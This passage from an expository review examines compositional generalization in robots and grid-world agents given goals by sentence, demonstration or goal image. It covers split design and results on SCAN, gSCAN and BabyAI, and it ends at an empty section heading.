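# Compositional generalization in agents given goals by language, by demonstration or by goal image

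## Three ways to give an agent a goal, and what counts as a new combination

Compositional generalization is success on new combinations of parts that a learner encountered in other combinations during training. The idea comes from the study of language. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat", a stock example used in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019). For a robot, the parts are actions, objects and places. A robot that has learned to put a cup in a bowl and a sponge on a tray generalizes in this way if it can also put the cup on the tray.

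A person who wants the cup on the tray can tell the robot so by typing a sentence, playing it a recording of the task, or giving it a picture of the desired result. The choice matters for instructing AI systems in general, because people cannot demonstrate every goal in advance. *Scale Up Strategically* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds tabletop commands from six verbs, six colors, six objects, six sizes and five positions. Those 29 values yield 6,480 commands. Recording each command once, at a minute apiece, would take 108 hours, and robots usually need many recordings per task. A form of goal that let agents reuse what they had already learned would save most of that labor.

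### The policy and its task embedding

A policy is the learned rule that turns observations and a goal into actions. Researchers often write it as π(a | s, z), the probability of action a given the current observation s and a vector z, called the task embedding, that represents the goal. The policy needs z because the camera image alone may not determine what to do. For example, a robot in front of a full bin cannot tell from the image which item someone wants (*Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, 2020).

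A separate network, the encoder, computes z from the user's command. *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022), which describes a robot that takes sentences or videos of people as commands, writes this step as q(z | w), where w is the command. For a sentence, the encoder is usually a language model. Yu and Mooney (2022), in *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, run the words through one and average the resulting vectors. For a demonstration, they tile a few frames of the recording into a single picture and pass it through an image network. A goal image is already a single picture, so an image network can encode it directly. The policy receives the command only as z, so it cannot distinguish between two commands that the encoder maps to the same vector.

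A language-conditioned policy receives its goal as a sentence when somebody uses it, while a demonstration-conditioned policy receives a recording of someone or something doing the task. In all these cases, the usual training method is behavioral cloning, which adjusts the policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. It does this by raising the sum of log π(a | s, z) over every recorded step, where a is the action, s is the state and z is the goal.

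That last point causes confusion because demonstrations now have two roles. Most language-conditioned robots learn from demonstrations. People steer the arm through each task, someone labels each recording with a sentence, and behavioral cloning trains the robot to imitate the recorded actions. When the robot is in use, it gets only the sentence. A demonstration-conditioned robot learns from the same kind of data but also gets a recording as its command when it is in use. The two roles are easy to tell apart in the work of Jang and colleagues, where the training data show robot arms under human control and the video commands show people doing the task with their own hands. When papers in this literature compare "language" with "demonstrations", they are nearly always comparing commands, and both robots may have learned from identical recordings.

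Goal images are easier to obtain for training than sentences, which someone has to write. Any frame in a recording can serve as the goal for the frames before it, because the robot actually reached the state it shows. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe this relabeling in *Bridging Language and Action*, a survey of the field.

Researchers often use a pretrained encoder, which has learned from a large body of text or images before any training on robot data. They frequently freeze it, so that robot training leaves it unchanged. Another common technique, contrastive alignment, trains encoders to give similar vectors to a sentence and a recording of the same task, and dissimilar vectors to mismatched pairs. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (2023) aligns sentences with goal images in a similar way, so that unlabeled recordings can still help train a policy that takes sentences.

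### What a sentence, a picture and a recording each fix

A sentence specifies a set of acceptable final arrangements of the objects on a table. For example, "Build an L-like shape from red blocks", an instruction in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), is satisfied by an L in any corner of the table, facing any way. A goal image specifies a single arrangement, while a demonstration specifies the arm's whole path from its first position to its last.

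Gu, Kirmani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches* that language under-specifies the end state, because many end states would satisfy the same instruction, while a goal image over-specifies it, because the image includes the background and irrelevant objects. A full video over-specifies the entire path. If a goal image of a cup on a tray is taken literally, the task is unfinished when a spoon at the edge of the table has shifted by a centimeter.

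Goal images can also leave parts of the goal unspecified. *Rearrangement* (2020) notes that a goal image does not show where an out-of-view object should go, and may not show that one object belongs inside another.

The other correction, which matters more for new combinations, is that a recorded demonstration can specify every detail of its own scene and still leave the goal unclear in the next one. Yu and Mooney give the example of a demonstration in which a cup goes into a red container at the front left. If the containers are then moved, the user could have meant the red one, the front one or the left one. A short sentence would have made clear which. A goal image from another room is ambiguous in the same way.

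If the goal image shows the robot's own table with the cup already on the tray, whoever made the image has done the combining, and the robot only has to make the table match. Given the sentence "put the cup on the tray", the robot has to combine the two parts itself. So two robots with the same score on new pairs may not have done the same thing if one was given images and the other sentences.

### Sixty tasks from sixteen parts

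With 10 objects, 6 containers and one kind of command, "put this object in that container", there are 60 tasks built from 16 parts. A split divides these tasks into a training set and a test set, and a held-out task is one used only for testing. Which tasks can researchers hold out while every object and container still appears in training?

The 60 tasks form a grid with a row for each of the ten objects and a column for each of the six containers. Every row and every column must keep at least one training task. This takes at least ten training tasks, one per object, and ten are enough if together they use all six containers. That leaves 50 tasks for the test.

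Ten is still a poor choice, because each object then goes into exactly one container throughout training. A policy that learns "cup, therefore red bowl" and ignores the container in the command gets every training task right, so this rule fits the data as well as the intended one. The problem also occurs outside toy grids. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* that objects, destinations and backgrounds in robot datasets tend to come in fixed combinations because collecting the data is expensive.

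Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, describe several ways to cover every value of each factor without covering every combination. Their "L" pairs one object with every container and one container with every object, which on this grid makes 15 training tasks and leaves 45 held out. Their "Stair" alternates between changing the object and changing the container. It also uses 15 tasks here, but five of the ten objects appear with two containers each, whereas in the L only one object appears with more than one container. With N factors of k values each, covering every combination takes on the order of k^N changes to the scene, while covering every value takes on the order of kN, so the savings grow quickly with the number of factors.

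A part that appears in training may still be rare there. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019), a study of question answering, calls the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. In a good split, the atoms should be about as frequent in training as in the test, and the compounds should differ as much as possible between the two. The paper measures the difference in atom frequencies with an atom divergence, 1 − Σ√(pq), where p and q are an atom's share of the training set and of the test set. It is 0 when the shares agree and 1 when the two sets have no atom in common. A similar formula for compounds gives most weight to whether a compound occurs in training at all.

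One split of the 60-task grid meets both demands perfectly. Each object is paired with three containers in training and the other three in the test, and each container with five objects in training and the other five in the test. With objects and containers as the atoms and whole pairs as the compounds, the atom divergence is 0 and the compound divergence is 1. The L split has an atom divergence of about 0.32, far above the ceiling of 0.02 that Keysers and colleagues set, because the one object and the one container that dominate training never appear in the test. If a robot fails on the L split, the reason may be that most objects and containers appeared in only one training task.

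*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) argues that compound divergence is too vague to serve as a general measure, because a higher value can mean either that the test demands more generalization or that the training set gives the test cases broader support. It seems safer to report which pairs were in training and how often each part occurred.

Several other things can be new in a test besides the pair, and papers often file them all under "new tasks".

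| Test case | What is new |
|---|---|
| "Put the cup in the red bowl"; both familiar, never together | The combination |
| A training command, with the cup in another spot | The placement |
| "Put the cup in the scarlet bowl"; training always used "red" | A word |
| "Put the whisk in the red bowl"; no whisk in training | An object, and usually a word |
| "Put the cup in the red bowl, then the sponge in the box" | The length of the sequence |

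Only the first row of the table is compositional generalization in the sense that matters here. *VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), whose benchmark uses commands that mix text and images, separates some of these cases into levels: new placements, new combinations of familiar objects and textures, new objects and textures, and new tasks. *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (2024) illustrates the second level with a robot that has seen red objects and squares but never a red square. The last row, a longer sequence of familiar steps, is the most similar to the first. It also recombines parts, but it gives errors more time to build up, so a failure there may have nothing to do with combining.

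These distinctions matter especially when a test compares goals given by language, demonstration and image. An agent may not know the word for a new object, but a goal image or demonstration shows it the object directly. A test with many new objects therefore favors images and demonstrations for a reason unrelated to recombination.

### Why either side might win

One advantage of giving goals in language is that different commands share words. The word "cup" appears in all six cup commands on the grid, so a command for a held-out pair contains only words the robot saw in training. With plain task numbers, even if tasks 41 and 47 both involve the cup, their numbers don't show it. Sentences also leave out the tablecloth and the path of the arm, so the robot has fewer chances to learn the wrong thing. And they can express things that a picture of the result cannot, such as the prohibitions ("stay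 away from the yellow bottle") and mid-task corrections that Yao and colleagues mention.

This argument does not establish that the policy will use the words separately. Thirty training sentences give thirty vectors, and a large enough network could learn a separate response to each. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is a real risk under behavioral cloning because the training signal is only the final action, which already mixes the contributions of the object, the skill and the surroundings.

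Recordings and pictures have the advantage over words when the difficulty lies in space or movement. The angle of a plug, the moment of contact and the speed of approach are tedious to describe but easy to show, and the user doesn't need a name for anything. Gu and colleagues also point out that folding a towel may take an arm movement much like picking something up and putting it down, yet "fold" is a new word to a robot that has only heard "pick" and "place". The new task is therefore much closer to the old ones when it is described by its path than when it is described in words. Which tasks count as recombinations of familiar parts depends partly on the form of the goal.

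Language goals and image goals also require effort at different stages. *Incorporating Task Progress Knowledge for Subgoal Generation in Robotic Manipulation* (2024) contrasts the expense of labeling recordings with sentences with the large supply of unlabeled recordings that can train a policy on visual goals. Once the policy is in use, a sentence is easier to provide because it takes seconds, while a goal image may require someone to arrange the scene first.

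How much each kind of goal helps with a new pair depends largely on what makes the pair difficult. If it is hard to work out which object and which container the user means, words the agent has learned from other tasks should help a great deal. If the movement is hard, because this cup has to enter this container at an unusual angle, the sentence helps little and a recording might help a lot.

### What a matched comparison must hold constant

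In a matched comparison, only the form of the goal differs. The held-out pairs, the robot recordings, the policy network, the way z enters that network, and the test scenes all stay the same. Experiments can meet these obvious conditions and still give misleading results.

The scene must leave the goal open. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) points out that a robot needs an instruction only when what it observes does not already determine the task. With one cup and one bowl on the table, every form of goal will appear to work equally well, and so will giving no goal. With three objects and two containers, a robot that picks an object and a container at random succeeds one time in six, which provides a baseline for judging scores.

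The source of the demonstration or goal image also matters. If the demonstration shows the same layout as the test, a robot could succeed by repeating the movement, but if the layout is different, the robot faces the red-or-left problem described above. Both setups are valid, but they test different abilities, even though a language instruction would be much the same in both.

The hardest condition to meet is that the encoders be comparable. Jang and colleagues used a frozen sentence encoder pretrained on text in many languages, while their video encoder was trained on the project's own videos and robot recordings. Any difference between sentences and videos in such a design is partly a difference in how much training the encoders had. Using pretrained encoders for both is better but still not equal, because no amount of video corresponds to a given amount of text, and an encoder trained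 on photographs may work poorly on simulated scenes. The most informative design is probably one that tests each form of goal with and without pretraining and checks whether the same form does better both times.

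## SCAN and gSCAN: following new commands made of familiar words

SCAN and gSCAN are perhaps the most widely used tests of whether a learner can follow new commands made of familiar words, and neither involves a robot. Lake and Baroni (2018) introduced SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity* as a set of short navigation commands, each paired with the one sequence of actions that carries it out. Two years later, gSCAN put similar commands into a small grid world with objects. Because every goal in both benchmarks is a sentence, they cannot show whether sentences work better than demonstrations or goal images, but they show how well a learner follows new commands when the same words recur from one command to the next.

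### How a SCAN command becomes actions

SCAN's commands use 13 words, and its answers use six actions: WALK, RUN, LOOK, JUMP, LTURN and RTURN. The verbs "walk", "run", "look" and "jump" each name one action. A direction after the verb puts a turn before the action, so "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. "Opposite" doubles the turn, and "around" means turning and acting four times, which makes a full circle. "Turn" takes the same directions but adds no action. That gives 34 phrases. Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102. "And" or "after" can join any two of those, so there are 102 + 2 × 102², or 20,910, commands in total.

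Take "jump around left after walk twice". The translation works from the outside in:

1. "After" reverses the order of the two halves, so the actions for "walk twice" come first.
2. "Twice" repeats the phrase before it, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK.
3. "Around left" puts a left turn before the action and does this four times, so "jump around left" becomes LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.
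4. Joining the halves gives WALK WALK LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP, ten actions in all.

The correct response to a SCAN command doesn't depend on where the learner is or what is nearby. A learner that worked out these few rules from a small fraction of the 20,910 commands would get all of them right.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, then the standard tool for machine translation. One network, the encoder, takes in the command word by word and turns it into a vector. A second, the decoder, produces the actions one at a time from that vector. Some versions also had attention, which lets the decoder draw on individual words of the command for each action. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations and counted an answer as correct only if every action was right.

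### Near-perfect on one split, near zero on another

The random split put 80% of the commands in the training set and the rest in the test set. The best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. When trained on only 4% of the commands, it still got about 93% right, and with 2% it got about 54%. However, the test commands were not very new. Even in the 2% split, each half of a test command also occurred in the training set, eight times on average, so the network mostly had to join familiar halves.

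The length split trained networks on every command that needs up to 22 actions and tested them on longer ones, which need 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8%, and nearly all of its successes were on the shortest test sequences. Some of the failures came from stopping too early, since accuracy rose to 60.2% when the researchers forced the decoder to continue to the correct length.

In SCAN's best-known split, the training set contains the verb "jump" only by itself, along with every command that uses the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". The test set contains all the commands that combine "jump" with other words, such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left". To make sure the network learned the word, Lake and Baroni showed it the bare command "jump" in about 10% of training steps. The best network got 1.2% of the test commands right.

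The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy. The network never saw "turn left" in a longer command during training, but it still produced LTURN thousands of times, because the action sequences for "walk left" and "jump left" both begin with LTURN. In the "jump" experiment, the network produced JUMP only in reply to the single word "jump". Performance on "turn left" was still inconsistent. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

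Lake and Baroni also compared the vectors the encoder had learned. The vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", with cosine similarities of 0.73 and 0.65, where 1 means the same direction. The nearest neighbor of "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. Nothing in training led the network to treat "jump" like the other verbs, so what it had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump twice". When 8 longer "jump" commands were added to training, accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands reached 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

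### What the splits measure

A failure of that kind looks more like trouble learning a new word than trouble combining known ones. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) made this objection to the "jump" split in *Rearranging the Familiar*, although two of them had designed it. They built new splits in which every word appears in many training commands and only certain combinations are missing. They then tested the network that had done best overall in the original study.

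| Missing from training | Still in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "walk around right", "jump around left" | 98.43% |
| Any verb with "opposite right" | "jump opposite left", "walk right" | 47.62% |
| Any verb followed directly by "right" | "jump left", "walk around right" | 23.49% |
| Any verb with "around right" | "jump around left", "walk right" | 2.46% |

In the top row, the network has seen "around right" with three other verbs and has to use it with a fourth. In the bottom row, "around" has appeared only with "left" in training, so the network has to separate the two words and rebuild the phrase with "right". A rule that treats "around left" as a single unit fits all the training data. The same problem arises when each object in a training set goes into exactly one container.

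When Loula and colleagues added the roughly 1,100 commands that contain "look around right" to the training set, the network carried out "jump around right" almost perfectly. With only 64 of these commands, its accuracy was about 70%. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of added commands, which they take as a sign that the network was accumulating cases rather than learning the rule.

The length split has a similar flaw. A phrase such as "jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, so no command containing it can be in the training set. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that such phrases appear in about 80% of the test commands. Most test commands therefore require both a longer sequence and a combination missing from training, so a low score doesn't show which caused the failure.

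SCAN may also be too easy. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, observed that a learner can translate a SCAN command almost phrase by phrase, without keeping track of the actions it has already produced. They tested this by removing the connection that tells the decoder its previous action. The network still scored 100% on the random split, and its score on the "turn left" split rose from 59.1% to 90.8%. They then reversed the task, calling it NACS, so that the network had to produce commands from actions. Four left turns, for example, could come from "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", so the network has to keep track of which phrasing it has begun. On the random split of NACS, removing the same connection lowered the score from 99.8% to 51.2%. A high score on SCAN may therefore reflect a simple strategy that would fail on most other problems.

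The "jump" split is hard partly because SCAN's vocabulary is tiny. Only three other verbs behave like "jump", which is little evidence that verbs form a category. Patel and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding more verbs to the training set makes the split much easier. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* repeats the test with small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, adding up to 90 invented verbs, such as "qwert", while keeping the amount of training data about the same. Accuracy on held-out "jump" commands was 3% with 10 extra verbs and as high as 93% with 90. Accuracy on held-out sentence patterns improved similarly when the training set contained more patterns of the same type.

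The number of different parts a given part is combined with in training may matter more than how often it appears. I think this is the most useful lesson of the SCAN literature for anyone collecting robot data.

### Two solutions that use worked examples

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) returned to their own benchmark with a method called meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning from a few examples. Here, each problem has ten study examples, which pair commands with their correct action sequences, and a new command to carry out. In 95% of the problems, the training procedure shuffles the meanings of "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right", so "jump" might mean WALK in one problem and LTURN in the next. The network,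 an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, therefore has to infer these meanings from the study examples rather than memorize them, and then combine them with words whose meanings stay fixed, such as "twice" and "after".

After this training, the network got 99.78% of the "jump" test commands right, and it scored higher on the held-out "around right" and "opposite right" commands. The same transformer with ordinary training and no study examples scored 0.73% on "jump", 48.87% on "around right" and 0% on "opposite right".

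The shuffling can also turn a training command such as "walk twice" into "jump twice", with "jump" taking another word's meaning, so the network gets practice with "jump" in the positions that the split withholds. This is consistent with Lake and Baroni's conclusion that the method works when a new problem resembles the problems met in training. The length split doesn't meet that condition, because shuffling words never produces longer sequences, and the network failed on every test command in that split.

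People also make mistakes on this kind of task. In a related experiment with invented words, 25 participants studied 14 examples and then gave the right answer to 80.7% of new instructions. They were right 72.5% of the time even when the answer was longer than any they had studied.

A different approach solved the length split. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) did no training and instead put worked examples into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The model was code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. Eight examples showed how to break a long command into shorter ones, and another 14 showed how to translate commands into actions. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the procedure with "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first lists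 the parts "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates them in order, with each answer added to the prompt before the next part, so every step goes only slightly beyond one it has already completed.

This method got 99.7% of the length split right. With the same 14 translation examples but no decomposition, the model scored 16.2%. Both prompts used a shorthand in which "look twice" becomes "LOOK" * 2, and a script expanded it afterwards. The model therefore never had to write out 48 actions, but the shorthand alone can't explain the gain. The size of the gain also depended on the model. An earlier version, code-davinci-001, reached 60.7% with decomposition.

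In both solutions, the model receives worked examples along with the command. This is not demonstration-conditioning in the sense used here, because the examples show other commands and the goal is still a sentence. Zhou and colleagues chose their 14 examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, which requires knowledge of the grammar that a robot's user would rarely have. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a broader pattern in which networks can combine familiar parts by learning from examples in their input, even when ordinary training of their weights does not give them that ability.

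In 2025 and 2026, whether SCAN counted as solved depended on the method. *Neuro-symbolic NLP*, a review, reports that the Compositional Program Generator, which learns explicit rules for combining words, scores 100% on every split after training on 14 examples. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) cautions that many near-perfect scores rely on extra generated training data or on special architectures that nobody has shown to work at scale beyond such benchmarks.

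Ordinary training still does badly on the length split, even when it starts from a pretrained language model. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two fairly small models from 2024, to reproduce SCAN's answers, which is the text equivalent of behavioral cloning. Llama scored 11.88% on the length split and 69.03% on "turn left", while Qwen scored 18.41% and 78.06%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for the quality of their complete answers, raised the best length scores only to 23.44% for Llama and 22.68% for Qwen. That Llama model matched the correct pattern of actions at 92% of positions, so many of its wrong answers must have been nearly right.

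These scores show that a model can have extensive knowledge of language and still fail to apply a simple rule to longer cases after learning to imitate short ones. They don't show that SCAN is beyond current AI, since a prompted model had nearly solved the length split four years earlier. Researchers now also use SCAN as a small, controlled setting for studying how networks fail. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), for instance, trains transformers of several sizes on between 4% and 80% of the commands to test a method for predicting their errors.

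### gSCAN: the same idea in a grid world

A SCAN command has the same answer whatever the surroundings. This makes SCAN a poor model of a robot's work, where "the small cup" can be a different object on every table. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced gSCAN, short for grounded SCAN.

The agent stands in a grid of 6 by 6 cells that contains circles, squares and cylinders in four colors and four sizes. It receives a description of every cell and a command such as "walk to the small red circle" or "push the square while spinning". It must produce the whole sequence of actions, choosing from walk, push, pull, stay, turn left and turn right. Objects of the two larger sizes are heavy and take two pushes or two pulls to move one cell. Commands can also include adverbs such as "cautiously", which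 requires the agent to look both ways before each step.

The training set has more than 300,000 commands, each with a grid and a correct action sequence. Networks learn from these by behavioral cloning. Eight of the nine tests use this training set. The length test has its own training set and a larger 12 by 12 grid.

The original baseline uses a recurrent network for the command and a convolutional network for the grid. A year later, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, tried a transformer with cross-modal attention, which lets the model use the grid when processing each word and the words when processing each grid cell. In earlier models, information passed only from the words to the grid. The scores are the percentage of action sequences that were entirely correct.

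| Test | What is new | Original baseline | Cross-modal transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Only the arrangement of the grid | 97.69 | 99.95 |
| Yellow squares | The phrase "yellow square"; in training, commands called these objects just "square" | 54.96 | 99.90 |
| Red squares | A red square as the target; in training, red squares were only in the background | 23.51 | 99.25 |
| Relative size | Calling a size-2 circle "small" when the others are larger | 35.02 | 99.02 |
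| Heavy squares | Pushing a size-3 square, which the agent had only pulled | 92.52 | 99.98 |
| South-west | A target to the south-west of the agent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Cautiously" | An adverb with one training example | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | The pair; both parts were common in training | 22.70 | 22.16 |
| Length | Sequences of more than 15 actions | 2.10 | Not tested |

The baseline's scores on the colored squares were unstable. On yellow squares, the standard deviation across three runs was 39 points, so whether a network learned the combination could depend on chance. Its 35% on relative size came mostly from guessing. When a command gave the color as well as the size, the grid always held two circles of that color, and the baseline picked the right one about half the time.

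The transformer had none of these problems, and much of the gain came from its cross-modal attention. Without it, accuracy fell to about 31% on yellow squares, 32% on red squares and 43% on relative size. A general-purpose network given goals in language therefore passed tests of what most people would mean by a new combination of familiar parts.

This success required a lot of data and did not carry over to moderately more complex commands. Accuracy on most tests dropped sharply when Qiu and colleagues used less than about 40% of the 360,000 training examples, or some 144,000, which is still a lot for a very small vocabulary. They also wrote new commands that identify an object by its position, such as "a blue square north of a red circle". On these, the same type of network scored 64% when red squares were held out and 50% when the phrase "yellow square" was. When the new part was the relation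 "south west of", it scored 49.5%, and removing the cross-modal attention that had solved the original tests raised that to 87%.

### Why three of the compositional splits stayed hard

Qiu and colleagues checked where the agent ended up when it failed. On the two adverb tests, it reached the right place 98% of the time for "cautiously" and 88% for pulling while spinning. It had identified the correct object but got there, or moved the object, in the wrong way.

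In the south-west test, the agent has to walk both south and west to reach its target. It had walked in each direction in training, but never in one after the other. The transformer stopped in the correct row or the correct column in about 78% of cases, but never in both. Ruis and colleagues had found the same with the baseline, even though its attention was on the correct cell. The command is something like "walk to a blue square", which contains nothing new and doesn't mention the direction, so better language understanding would not supply the missing sequence of turns. *Recursive Decoding* (2022), which addresses this test and the length test, describes both as problems of generating new kinds of action sequence.

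The "cautiously" test resembles SCAN's "jump" test more than a true recombination, because the agent has to learn a word from one example among hundreds of thousands. More examples helped the baseline only slightly, and with 50 it reached 4.63%. Pulling while spinning fits the definition of compositional generalization exactly, because the training set had 66,229 examples of "while spinning" and 68,700 of "pull", but none that combined them. However, gSCAN has three verbs, so "while spinning" had appeared with only two of them. The SCAN experiments with invented verbs make this a plausible part of the explanation, though none of these studies tested it on gSCAN.

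The heavy-square test, which even the baseline passed, fits the same account. It too pairs a familiar verb with an object that the verb had never been used on, but the required action sequences were already common because the agent had pushed heavy circles and cylinders more than 32,000 times. Across gSCAN, the networks learned to recombine words that identify an object but failed when a new combination required an unfamiliar sequence of actions.

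Specialized methods have made limited progress on these tests. Ruis and colleagues created extra training examples by swapping phrases that occur in similar contexts. This raised the red-square score to 78.77% but did not improve scores on the three hard tests. *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) reported the first nonzero score on the south-west test. In the comparison by Qiu and colleagues, its network scores 11.52% on that test and 1.14% on "cautiously".

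*Improved Compositional Generalization by Generating Demonstrations for Meta-Learning* (2023) applies the idea of study examples to gSCAN. An example in gSCAN is useful only if it suits the current grid, so a model generates demonstrations for that grid, and a second step uses them to work out the new command. The paper identifies the south-west test and both adverb tests as the ones that need this kind of help. As with SCAN, the demonstrations are supporting material, and the user still gives the goal as a sentence.

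### What a language-only test can establish

The results show that giving an agent goals in language is not enough to make it recombine what it knows. Networks trained on SCAN saw "around" and "right" as separate words in thousands of commands but could not combine them. The transformer trained on gSCAN could not pull while spinning, even after more than 66,000 examples each of pulling and spinning. Whether networks recombined familiar words depended heavily on how many other words each word was combined with in training, on the architecture, and on whether worked examples were available at test time.

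The results give no reason to prefer demonstrations or goal images over language, because neither benchmark tests them. The same networks might have failed just as badly with those goals. Adding them to gSCAN would be easy, since a program already generates all the recordings, but the scores would need careful interpretation. A recording of another agent pulling a square while spinning already contains the combination that the test withholds. A goal image would show where the square should end up, but not that the agent should spin.

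## BabyAI: language goals with demonstrations as training data

BabyAI, like gSCAN, is a grid world with goals given in language. A gSCAN agent receives a description of every cell in its grid, but a BabyAI agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it and has to explore to find everything else. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built BabyAI to measure how much training an agent needs before it follows instructions reliably. Some of their agents learned from demonstrations and others by trial and error, but every agent received its goal as a sentence, so the results don't compare goals given by demonstration with goals given in language.

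### The grid, the language and the levels

BabyAI's rooms contain balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colors. The agent can turn, move forward, pick things up, drop them and open doors. A locked door opens only with a key of the same color.

The instructions use four commands: "go to", "pick up", "open" and "put" one thing "next to" another. An object phrase has one of two articles, one of six colors or none, and one of four locations (such as "behind you") or none. That makes 70 phrases for each of the four object types, and so 280 "go to" commands. The agent can't pick up doors, so there are 210 "pick up" commands and 210 × 280 "put next to" commands. "Open" applies only to doors, which adds 70 commands and brings the total to 59,360. A group is one command or two joined by "and", so there are g = 59,360 + 59,360² groups. An instruction is one group or two joined by "then" or "after you",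 so there are g + 2g², or about 2.48 × 10¹⁹, possible instructions.

In the instruction "pick up the blue box behind you after you go to the red ball and open a door", "after" works as it does in SCAN, so the agent must go to the ball and open a door before picking up the box. "And" lets it do those first two tasks in either order. Any door will do, but the box must be blue and behind the agent's starting position. If the box is in a locked room, the agent must also find the right key, which the instruction doesn't mention.

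The 19 levels introduce these difficulties a few at a time. GoToObj has one object in one room, so the agent can ignore the instruction. GoToLocal adds other objects, and GoTo spreads them over a maze of nine rooms. Two other single-room levels are PickupLoc, which uses location words, and PutNextLocal, which requires moving one object next to another. BossLevel, the hardest, combines everything, including compound instructions and locked doors that the agent has to discover for itself.

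### How much training the agents needed

A planning program called the bot supplied the demonstrations. With a million of them per level, behavioral cloning reached at least 99% success on all single-room levels but only 77% on BossLevel. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues then estimated the minimum number of demonstrations an agent would need to reach 99% on six of the easier levels. They also trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and receives a reward only when it completes the whole instruction.

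| Level | Demonstrations needed (thousands) | Reinforcement learning episodes needed (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey (red ball among gray boxes) | 8–12 | 16–17 |
| GoToRedBall (red ball among mixed objects) | 50–62 | 261–334 |
| GoToLocal | 149–193 | 903–1,114 |
| PickupLoc | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 |
| PutNextLocal | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 |
| GoTo | 341–409 | 816–1,964 |

At the midpoints of these ranges, reinforcement learning needed 1.6 times as many episodes as imitation learning needed demonstrations on the easiest level, and almost 9 times as many on PutNextLocal. But a demonstration is harder to obtain than an episode, because someone has to provide a complete solution, while an episode needs only a simulator and a check on whether the agent succeeded.

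The number of demonstrations needed also depended on their source. On GoToLocal, 74,000 to 82,000 were enough when they came from an agent that had mastered the level by reinforcement learning, perhaps because that agent had the same kind of network as the learner. When the bot demonstrated mainly missions the learner had failed, 93,000 to 107,000 were enough.

Training on a simpler level first usually reduced the number of demonstrations a harder level required. After pretraining on GoToLocal, agents needed 71,000 to 89,000 demonstrations to solve PickupLoc, about a third of the usual number. They needed 183,000 to 216,000 for GoTo, roughly half the usual number, and 188,000 to 231,000 for PutNextLocal. Pretraining on a maze with a single object instead increased the number needed for GoTo to between 444,000 and 602,000. An agent can solve that maze without understanding the instruction,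 so GoToLocal probably helped by teaching agents to link words to objects rather than to navigate.

These savings don't count the demonstrations needed to learn the simpler level. GoToLocal takes about 150,000 demonstrations or more, which is roughly what it saves on GoTo or PickupLoc and well above what it saves on PutNextLocal. A curriculum like this therefore reduces the total number of demonstrations mainly when several harder levels share it. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that methods would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before real people could teach the agents.

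In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) raised imitation's success on BossLevel from 77% to 90.4%, again with a million demonstrations. They removed a step that discards visual detail, added shortcut connections around the layers that combine the grid with the instruction, and gave each object type, color and door state its own learned vector. Reinforcement learning also needed up to three times fewer episodes. With just 10,000 demonstrations, success on GoTo rose from 70.4% to 96.1%. All three changes concern how the network handles visual input, so problems with vision probably caused a good part of the apparent difficulty with compound instructions. The scores for the full set of levels come from one training run each, so chance could explain the small drop from 87.2% to 84.0% on GoToImpUnlock, where the agent has to work out that it needs a key.

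### What the usual scores can't show

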